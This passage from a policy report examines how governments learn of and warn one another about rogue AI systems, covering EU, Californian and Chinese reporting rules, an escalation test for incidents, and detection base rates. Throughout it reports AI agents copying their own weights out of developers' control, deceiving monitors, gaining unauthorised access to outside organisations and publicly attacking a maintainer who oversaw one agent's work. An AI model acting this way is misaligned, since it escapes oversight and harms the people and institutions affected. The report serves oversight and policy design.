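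The five-day rule directly covers a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. The five days begin when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories also agree to look for incidents beyond their own logs, in media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

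The five-day rule has a gap. If an escaped agent bought access from an inference provider instead of moving its weights, its developer would have no exfiltration to report, and the rule would apply only if the agent's conduct amounted to a cyberattack or another serious breach.

### Disputes over the incidents of 2026

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU AI Act required companies to report incidents from the summer of 2026. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) writes that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the July break-in at Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

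OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Informal contact evidently gave the AI Office some information, but a foreign government could not count on that happening every time.

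In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. If it does not, the AI Office could lack a legal basis for demanding evidence that other governments would want.

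### What European authorities may pass on

In the EU, Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Omnibus added a second route for cases where the same company built both the model and the high-risk system based on it. The company then generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. That authority may not be in the country where the harm occurred.

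Article 78 governs confidentiality and has applied since August 2025. It protects trade secrets, investigations and national security interests, but allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The exchange must also be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. A foreign ministry or intelligence agency may not count as a regulator, which could matter if such a body ran the other country's warning channel.

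The article's confidentiality rules also do not affect authorities' existing rights and duties to issue warnings, including across borders. This seems to allow an urgent warning that omits business secrets, although it does not oblige anyone to send one. The rules are stricter for information the AI Office obtains by investigating an AI system under its new powers, because the Office may use that information only for the purposes of the Act.

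### California's list of critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

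The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

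California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes an injury, a condition that critics of such thresholds dispute. However, the developer must report deception by a model even if no one has been hurt.

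The Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law exempts reports from public records requests. It does not mention foreign governments, so a warning to another country would probably have to go through the federal government.

Federal policy could change this arrangement. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. A single federal standard could help foreign governments by giving them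 one counterpart, but only if it preserved a duty to report.

### China's deadlines in hours

China's rules set shorter deadlines but are less specific to AI. Under reporting measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force on 1 November 2025, network operators must report cybersecurity incidents graded "relatively major" or above. A leak of more than one million people's personal data would qualify. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to inform their sector regulator and the police. Central state bodies have two hours, and other operators have four hours to inform the provincial cyberspace authority. More serious incidents then go to the national level within an hour.

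An AI developer that runs a network can fall under these measures, and so can the victims of its AI. The measures apply when networks, systems or data are damaged, whether by an attacker, a software defect or something else. If an AI agent quietly copied itself out of the developer's network, the incident might not reach the required grade. If it did, the authorities could learn of the network incident within hours without learning that an AI agent was responsible.

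China's National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security among the dangers the state should prepare for. The plan organises the work of government bodies and sets no separate reporting deadline for AI developers. China's 2023 rule on generative AI does cover AI companies, but Wei and Heim describe duties to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content, neither of which is designed to detect an escaped agent. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, authorities may use information they gather while protecting networks only for that purpose. Warning others about a rogue agent might count as protecting networks, but the reporting measures don't expressly provide for telling a foreign government.

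| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Treatment of loss of control | May the recipient tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems; main rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority; in some cases the AI Office | Reportable only if it leads to a listed harm | Yes, to a regulator covered by a confidentiality arrangement |
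| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incidents; the Code expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories of the Code | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Self-exfiltration within 5 days; no general trigger for loss of control | Yes, on the same condition |
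| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Named, but only if it causes death or bodily injury; some deception is reportable without injury | Not mentioned; may tell the federal government |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network incidents graded "relatively major" or above | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector regulator and police, or cyberspace authorities | Not named; reportable only as a network incident | No express provision |
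| China's National Emergency Response Plan | Emergencies in general, with AI security among the dangers named | None specific to AI developers | Government bodies | No separate reporting trigger | No express provision for company reports |

### One escape, seen from California and Finland

Suppose the developer in the hospital case is based in California, sells its model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. On a Monday, its security staff find signs that an agent has copied the model's weights to rented computers in Finland. Nobody has been hurt, and the staff cannot yet rule out a human thief.

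In Europe, the suspicion is enough to justify a report, so the developer should notify the AI Office by Saturday, even though it cannot yet explain the cause. It may also have to inform the Finnish authorities. If it had not signed the Code, it would have no fixed deadline, and its lawyers could argue that an escape without visible harm was not a serious incident.

In California, the developer might never report the same facts. The law covers exfiltration only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report that the agent had deceived its monitors outside a test if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it would have 15 days to do so and some freedom to judge whether that condition was met. If the agent then disabled equipment at the hospital and a patient was in imminent danger, the 24-hour rule could apply. The AI Office might by then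 have had the report for a week.

The Finnish hosting company may have the most useful records but no duty to send them to anyone. It did not build or deploy the agent, so the AI Act's incident duties do not apply to it. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to report significant incidents affecting their own services, but a customer who pays for computers that keep working normally has not caused such an incident. Finnish officials would probably learn what the machines were doing only if the AI Office, the developer or the Chilean government told them where to look.

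The AI Office could thus know about an American company's escaped model before any public authority in the United States did. To share the developer's full report with the US government, it would need a confidentiality arrangement with the right American regulator. If the agent used an open model, there might be no company report in either jurisdiction.

### Ortega's regime for national security threats

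One proposal would make more of these early signs reportable. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that American developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would then be a reportable incident.

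This definition settles much of what must be reported before an incident occurs. Suppose a developer has claimed that its safeguards would keep an agent from copying its own weights. If an agent defeats one safeguard and is stopped by the next, the developer must report it, because the event has weakened the claim even though it harmed nobody. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead" to certain harms. Staff without the relevant expertise might find that hard to judge during a crisis.

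Ortega would give developers 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency through a telephone line or mailbox staffed around the clock. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of certain organisms. Nuclear operators must also report failures that came nowhere near causing harm. In 2024 one plant reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent.

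In Ortega's worked example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare phishing emails targeting employees of an electricity grid. The company had claimed that its safeguards could resist attempts to bypass them, so the discovery counts as an incident. Six hours later, the company calls the agency and describes the attack, the accounts it has blocked and what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid and passes technical details to law enforcement. Twenty days after the first report, with the attack contained, the agency obtains the full logs and access to the model, and discovers how the attacker got past the filter. It then requires all relevant developers to test for the same weakness.

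Under the proposal, a developer could reduce its reporting by making fewer claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. Ortega does not specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The regime also covers only publicly deployed systems and leaves open-weight models for later work. An agent that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not be covered unless the government extended national security cases to internal use, which Ortega considers possible in principle. That extension seems essential for rogue systems, because a developer may run its most capable models internally before releasing them.

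### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim offer a framework for comparing such schemes. They studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams, and identified seven ways in which the systems differ. The framework does not cover security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so it needs some adaptation for stolen or escaped models. The table applies the framework to the European duty and to Ortega's proposal.

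| Dimension | Options | Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly accountability, with some learning | Containment and learning, backed by legal powers |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Developers to the AI Office and national authorities; others may report too | Developers to a government agency |
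| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three | Threats to national security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm and serious breaches; near-miss data as background | Near misses and early warning signs as well as harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory duty; optional Code | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the agency |
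| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information requests, evaluations, possible fines, limited sharing abroad | Containment, investigation, compulsory changes |

Neither scheme pays enough attention to who reports. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. A hospital that notices an AI agent behaving strangely may likewise call its software supplier first. Wei and Heim suggest separate channels for different groups, but these can become numerous. Twenty-two American federal agencies together administer at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids some of this confusion by accepting many kinds of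 report at one contact point and forwarding each to the right agency.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

The case for a legal duty to report is that companies have the most reason to stay silent about their most damaging incidents. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent. Voluntary schemes can also fail to attract participants. Only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined a confidential system for reporting close calls, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and already withhold technical information about their models, so they may be no more willing to join.

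The case for voluntary reporting is that it can capture near misses. In a hospital study, fewer than one per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 per cent caused none. A duty to report only serious harm would miss most of what investigators could learn. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes details that identify the people reporting. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish them. Fear of liability also matters in medicine, where 72 per cent of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports.

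A legal duty can also encourage evasion. When American safety rules for cars were vague, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave regulators confusing answers. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. Firms that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. If a rogue agent is involved, the missing records could include the logs that a second government needs to recognise a copy of it.

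Wei and Heim observe that a single reporting system rarely achieves both learning and accountability, because the threat of penalties discourages people from volunteering information. For rogue AI, it is probably best to run two systems. The first would be a narrow legal duty to report suspected escapes, stolen weights and attempts to defeat a developer's controls, with a deadline closer to Ortega's 24 hours than to California's 15 days. In the second, a body without regulatory powers would accept reports of lesser failures. Those reports should be confidential rather than fully anonymous, because officials who may have to warn another country need to be able to ask the company follow-up questions.

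Developers would also need to know in advance which details the authorities might send abroad, or they could stop volunteering those details. In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to set up national incident reporting before it applies to join the agency's international system.

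## Deciding when to warn other governments

Once a company's report or an indicator reaches a government, officials have to decide whether to send a notice abroad. They can wait until the system has hurt someone or damaged something, or they can act as soon as a dangerous event occurs, such as the theft of model weights or a developer losing control of an agent. A threshold based on harm is easier to apply, because officials can count casualties or losses, and it produces few false alarms. But by the time a hospital in Chile has counted its losses, the agent responsible may be running in several other countries. A threshold based on events gives earlier warning, but some notices will be about events that would have caused no harm.

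Regulators in other fields have had to make the same choice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reviewed eight sets of rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety before designing a test for AI. Five of them show how the rules differ.

| Rules | What triggers a notice or response | Does harm have to come first? |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A listed disease, or "yes" to two of four questions | No |
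| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | An accident whose radioactive effects could cross a border, however mild it is at home | No |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others | No |
| EU rules for banks' computer systems (DORA) | Disruption of a critical service above set limits, such as 100,000 clients or 24 hours | Yes |
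| Humanitarian "Scale-Up" | A crisis that meets five criteria: scale, urgency, complexity, capacity and risk of failure | Yes |

Gomez and colleagues think a mixture of the two approaches is likely to suit general-purpose AI, because some incidents have a clear beginning while others consist of small harms spread across many users. For rogue systems, the case for using events as the trigger is stronger. The country that first sees the danger may not be the one harmed, so a government that waits for damage on its own territory could wait indefinitely while other countries are harmed.

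### The test for disease outbreaks

The most developed model is the International Health Regulations, under which more than 190 states tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that may threaten other countries. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the first version in 1969 covered a list of six diseases, which later amendments cut to cholera, yellow fever and plague. In 1995, as travel grew and new diseases emerged, governments asked for a thorough revision. The revision extended the rules to any potential emergency of international concern. A list of dangerous AI events could become outdated even faster, so there is good reason to add general questions to it.

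WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the present test. Four diseases go straight to notification: smallpox, wild-type polio, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

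1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is "yes", the state must notify WHO. Otherwise it does not notify yet, but reassesses the event when it learns more. Under the accompanying guidance, an event can count as serious even if officials have found few or no human cases.

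National authorities must have the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and they have 24 hours to tell WHO once they decide an event is notifiable. Three days could therefore pass between their receiving a report and notifying WHO. A state that finds evidence of a risk outside its own territory, such as an infected traveller, should also inform WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable.

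Officials who lack the information to answer the questions should still consult WHO. WHO generally may not share what they tell it with other states unless, for example, it has confirmed international spread or declared an emergency. A government can therefore ask for help with an ambiguous case without alarming its neighbours.

Much of this would carry over to AI. In the hospital case, Chilean officials could say on the first day that the event was unusual and that it had already reached Finland. Those two "yes" answers would be enough for a notice, even though nobody yet knew whether a person or an agent was behind the intrusion. The question about travel and trade is harder to adapt. A rough equivalent would be whether other countries might block an AI company's services or cut network connections in response. "Unusual" is harder to judge for AI agents than for influenza, because health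 authorities have decades of surveillance data to compare a new outbreak with.

### Eight criteria, applied in order

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 features that a test for AI incidents might consider and reduced them to eight criteria. Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident requires international coordination, "alert" means it warrants sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means it needs no international response. Escalations and alerts would both involve notifying other governments.

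Criterion 1 is whether AI was a causal factor. Assessors rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and if it is low, they keep the case open while they gather more evidence. The case of the Chilean intruder would therefore stay open. Criterion 2 is scope. The researchers exclude only incidents that existing regulation exempts, such as those involving military uses of AI.

Criterion 3 matters most for rogue systems, because it allows escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Any one of three events is enough:

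- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities have left the developer's control, and nobody has confirmed containment
- the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene, correct the system or shut it down

These events correspond to WHO's four diseases. Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for escalating them immediately: little time is left to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and its results. For instance, a developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them.

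Under criterion 4, assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a similar kind of deployment, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. If they find a match, they assess the incidents as a cluster and add up the harm. Under criterion 5, assessors identify the kind of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to infrastructure, and then rate it on a five-level scale from MIT's AI Risk Repository. They escalate if the harm reaches level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) in any one category.

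Criterion 6 concerns spread across borders. Assessors escalate when harm is confirmed in two or more jurisdictions. If harm is still spreading along a path that crosses a border, they escalate when containing it requires action in another country or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert. They would probably escalate the hospital case under this criterion. Chile can see files flowing to Finland and knows that only Finland can order the machines there to be switched off, although it does not know who the developer is and so cannot say whether the developer still has control.

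Criterion 7 covers incidents that are no longer spreading but have done permanent damage with consequences abroad. Assessors consider four stages of recovery: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the wider damage to society. *D* is the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). Assessors rarely know the true value in the first days, so they use the worst value consistent with the first reports, because a low early estimate could rule out responses that will not be available later. If nobody can regain control, *D* is automatically 1 for the later stages as well.

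Criterion 8 covers near misses. Assessors send an alert if the event would have reached level 4 or 5 had nobody averted it, and if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. They discard the rest.

The researchers left out intent because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours. States must likewise notify WHO of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Omitting intent also fits Elmgren and Koh's proposal to keep attribution out of a warning channel.

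### The results for ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They then varied the facts to see when the result would change. Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | 5 (severity) |
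| Users of xAI's Grok produced sexualised deepfakes on a mass scale | Escalate | 6 (spread), as a cluster |
| The agent platform Moltbook left a database exposed | Alert | 8 (near miss) |
| Chatbot users in several countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate | 6 (spread), as a cluster |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | 8 (near miss) |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard | 1 (cause) |
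| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | 2 (scope) |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | 1 (cause) |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used generative AI | Escalate | 5 (severity), as a cluster |
| A linked Russian network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | 5 (severity), as a cluster |

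The near-miss criterion covers cases like Moltbook, which a threshold based on actual harm would miss. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in less than three minutes. It held about 1.5 million authentication tokens and gave access to agents' accounts, some of them with financial permissions. The company secured the database within hours. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3, but malicious use of the same access could have reached 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

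The decisions to discard cases are less satisfying. The targeting case was probably the most severe of the ten, and the researchers suggest that assessors should at least be able to refer such cases to another body. They also wonder whether the ricin case called for a "hold for investigation" status, since confirmed help from an AI system would have triggered immediate escalation. Under the health rules, an event that fails WHO's test already stays under review, whereas "discard" suggests that officials can close the file. WHO's approach seems safer for a suspected rogue system, because evidence about the model and operator often arrives late.

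The results also provide little evidence about the criterion that matters most here. In the detailed walkthroughs, none of the ten incidents met any of the three conditions for immediate escalation. The main text describes the espionage campaign as an immediate escalation, but in the walkthrough it qualifies for escalation on severity, because Anthropic kept control throughout and could stop it. No test case involved stolen weights or a confirmed loss of control. The researchers completed the work before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which would have been a more demanding test.

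### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The coding agent that shamed a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post is the closest of the ten to a rogue system. It called itself "MJ Rathbun" and ran on the agent software OpenClaw. Nobody had identified its operator or the underlying model, and the agent may have written part of the document that defined its personality.

Gomez and colleagues were highly confident that AI had caused the incident, and no exemption applied. They found no reason for immediate escalation under criterion 3, because the agent had acted within its own environment and the "developer could still intervene". They found no similar earlier incidents. The harm was to one person's reputation, which they rated at level 2 or 3. Some of it was irreversible, but it was not spreading and had no consequences for other countries. Only criterion 8 applied, because an agent that retaliates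 against a person overseeing its work is a hazard that could reach level 4 or 5 if many agents behaved the same way. The result was therefore an alert.

The answer at criterion 3 is hard to accept as it stands. The condition is that the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and it isn't clear who could have confirmed it when nobody knew which developer or operator was responsible. But under a strict reading, officials would escalate every incident with an unidentified developer, including petty misuse of models that anyone can download. They could instead begin with an alert and escalate if nobody demonstrates control of the system within a set time, such as 24 hours.

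Criterion 8 also fits awkwardly, because the agent published the post and the harm, though small, was not averted. Still, an alert looks like the right result. One insulting blog post does not call for an international emergency response, but other governments would want to know that an agent had researched and attacked someone who stood in its way, especially if similar cases were appearing in their own countries.

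A sudden rise in attacks on maintainers would count as a pattern under criterion 4 and would probably push the combined harm over the severity threshold. If the agent had carried out offensive cyber operations against individuals, the case might have met the conditions for immediate escalation. Without the operator's records, the researchers could not even determine whether the agent had acted by itself or on a person's instructions.

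### Rules that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found that both laws mostly require confirmed harm before a developer has to report. They identify one clear exception, California's clause on models that deceive their developers. The EU's clause on fundamental rights is a partial exception, but a company would first have to work out which of many legal obligations apply and what a breach of each would look like in its data. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice narrows the gap between the Act and the criteria for companies that have signed it.

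These harm requirements can also delay warnings to other countries. If a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until someone is hurt, its government may have nothing to pass on during the days when a warning would help most. The researchers call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". Developers see the dangerous event but have the least reason to report it, while hospitals, police forces and foreign governments may see the harm without knowing where it came from.

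Waiting until harm reaches a set number of deaths or sum of money gives companies a clear rule and spares regulators a flood of speculation. The threshold can also be fairly low. DORA's thresholds include an economic impact of more than €100,000, far below California's figure for a catastrophic risk, and financial companies must add up incidents that share a root cause over six months. But even a modest loss threshold would not trigger a warning about an agent that copied itself to Finland and then did nothing visible for a month.

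Some dangers are what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, harms that continue at a low level with no clear start or end. The main example they give is psychological harm from chatbots, but the defence ministry whose supply-chain agent slowly takes over decisions has a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm only when losses exceed an agreed limit. A government could treat minor misconduct by agents the same way. For example, a steep rise in the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count could prompt an alert even if no single case justified one. To do this well, governments would need years of consistent data, which they do not have.

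A precise threshold is also useless to an official who cannot tell whether it has been crossed. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, stress that escalation rules depend on agreed definitions and on who holds which data at each stage. They list loss of control among the areas where definitions are weakest. The tests support their point about data, because relevant information was missing in nearly every case and developers usually held it.

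The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk, and different assessors might have answered some questions differently, as the coding agent case shows. The researchers also chose incidents that were already public and well documented, so the study cannot show how often officials using the criteria would raise a false alarm. They recommend exercises with several governments and companies as the next step.

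### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Rogue systems are presumably very rare among the agents in use, so even a monitor that is extremely accurate by most standards can raise far more false alerts than true ones. This is a problem for any event-based threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor screens 10 million agent sessions, of which 5 are rogue. It catches 90 per cent of the rogue sessions and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. On average it will raise 4.5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts are real. This happens because harmless sessions outnumber rogue ones by two million to one.

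Now suppose that analysts put every alert through an independent follow-up check, which passes 90 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones. About four true alerts and two false ones remain, and the share that is real rises to about 67 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which in this case multiplies the initial odds by the strength of each piece of evidence:

(5 / 9,999,995) × (0.9 / 0.00001) × (0.9 / 0.02) ≈ 2

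The first bracket is the odds that a random session is rogue. Each other bracket is the rate at which a test passes rogue sessions divided by the rate at which it passes harmless ones. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 67 per cent.

The improvement takes time. If each alert takes an analyst four hours, the 104 or so alerts require about 418 hours of work, or around 42 hours for a team of ten. That is close to the 48 hours that the health rules allow for assessment, and a real rogue agent could be copying itself in the meantime. Analysts could shorten the wait by examining the most dangerous-looking alerts first. The follow-up check also rejects a tenth of the true alerts, and the two stages together catch 81 per cent of rogue sessions.

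The calculation also assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which may be its weakest part. If both rely on the same developer's logs, a security exercise that triggers the monitor may also look like an escape to the analysts. If the follow-up check passed half of the false alerts instead of 2 per cent, about 50 false alerts would remain, and only 7 or 8 per cent of all the alerts that passed would be real. Officials who still believed the 67 per cent figure would be far too confident in the notices they sent.

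| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| With an independent follow-up check | 4.05 | 2 | 67% |
| With a follow-up check that passes half of the false alerts | 4.05 | 50 | 7.5% |

Rogue sessions may not be independent either. If all five are copies of the same agent, a monitor that misses one may well miss them all. The monitor would then catch either nearly all of them or none, even though it averages 4.5 true alerts.

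The number of rogue sessions is a guess, because no government knows the true figure. If there were 50 rogue sessions instead of 5, about 31 per cent of the monitor's alerts would be real. If there were only one, less than 1 per cent would be. An indicator that justifies a notice during a known outbreak of rogue agents might not justify one when no outbreak is known, even if the technical evidence is identical.

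A government may need to contact another government before it has finished checking a detection, because the best independent evidence may be abroad. For example, Chile's analysts may learn nothing more by rereading the hospital's logs, but the hosting company's records in Finland could quickly show whether the machines belong to a known backup service.

### One threshold or several levels

Whether a 4 per cent chance justifies a notice depends on what the notice asks for. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *b* the harm that a notice would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of sending one if it is not. Sending is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or

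*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Looking up one account takes the receiver little effort. If the benefit of a search in a real case is 49 times the burden of a wasted one, the threshold is 2 per cent, and the monitor's unchecked alerts would meet it. Shutting down servers that hundreds of businesses share would do far more harm if the alert were false. If a mistaken shutdown does as much harm as a correct one would prevent, the threshold is 50 per cent, and only an alert that had survived the independent check would qualify. Nobody can measure *b* and *c* precisely for a rogue AI system, but the formula shows why different requests need different levels of certainty.

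The main argument for graded levels of warning is that a government can share weak evidence early without claiming more than it knows, then raise the level as the evidence improves. The EU's NIS2 directive similarly requires more detail over time, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

A single threshold also has advantages. Receivers know what a notice means, and senders don't spend hours debating whether an event belongs at level two or level three. A government also cannot play down an embarrassing incident by assigning it the lowest level. Humanitarian agencies used to rank emergencies in three levels, but in 2018 they replaced these with a single decision on whether to activate the system-wide response. Two governments that already disagree about what counts as loss of control would probably disagree about the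 levels too.

Nuclear and health authorities avoid part of this dilemma by separating the duty to notify from the rating of severity. Under the convention on nuclear accidents, the only trigger for notification is possible effects across a border. The seven-level scale of nuclear events informs the public and does not determine whether a state must notify. Governments amended the health rules in 2024 to add a top level, the "pandemic emergency", which the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes as a new warning level. It applies to an international emergency from a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires rapid coordinated action. WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak has reached this level, but the notifying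 state still applies the same test of four questions.

For rogue AI systems, this division seems better than either a single alarm or a long scale. Governments could agree on one low threshold for making contact, perhaps the three events in criterion 3 plus a short set of questions like WHO's. They could then use the level to indicate what the sender wants the receiver to do, and two levels might be enough. On the first day, Chile would ask Finland to check who rented the machines and what they were running. If the records ruled out a backup service and nobody could show that they controlled the agent, Chile would raise the level and ask Finland to isolate the machines.

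## What a notice would contain, worked through on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Governments have published no agreed form for notices about rogue AI systems, but two existing lists supply most of the fields. The first is in the framework for AI incident reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, issued in 2025. The second is in the convention on nuclear accidents, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl.

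The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is a real case on which to test such a form. The victim, the developer and an outside investigator have all published accounts, so much of what each knew, and when, can be reconstructed.

### Two lists to build on

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. They collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Ten of the final 29 appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the other 19 fill gaps. Some criteria call for free text, and others offer a list of options so that officials can compare incidents.

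Only seven of the criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. This makes sense for a scheme that lets anyone report an incident and helps policymakers learn from it afterwards, but a government that may have to act within hours needs the date and the country more than a severity grade.

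The OECD also uses "incident" only for events that lead to harm. If an AI system had escaped but not yet done any harm, officials would probably have to file the escape as a "hazard" or a "serious hazard", even though it might be their most urgent message of the year.

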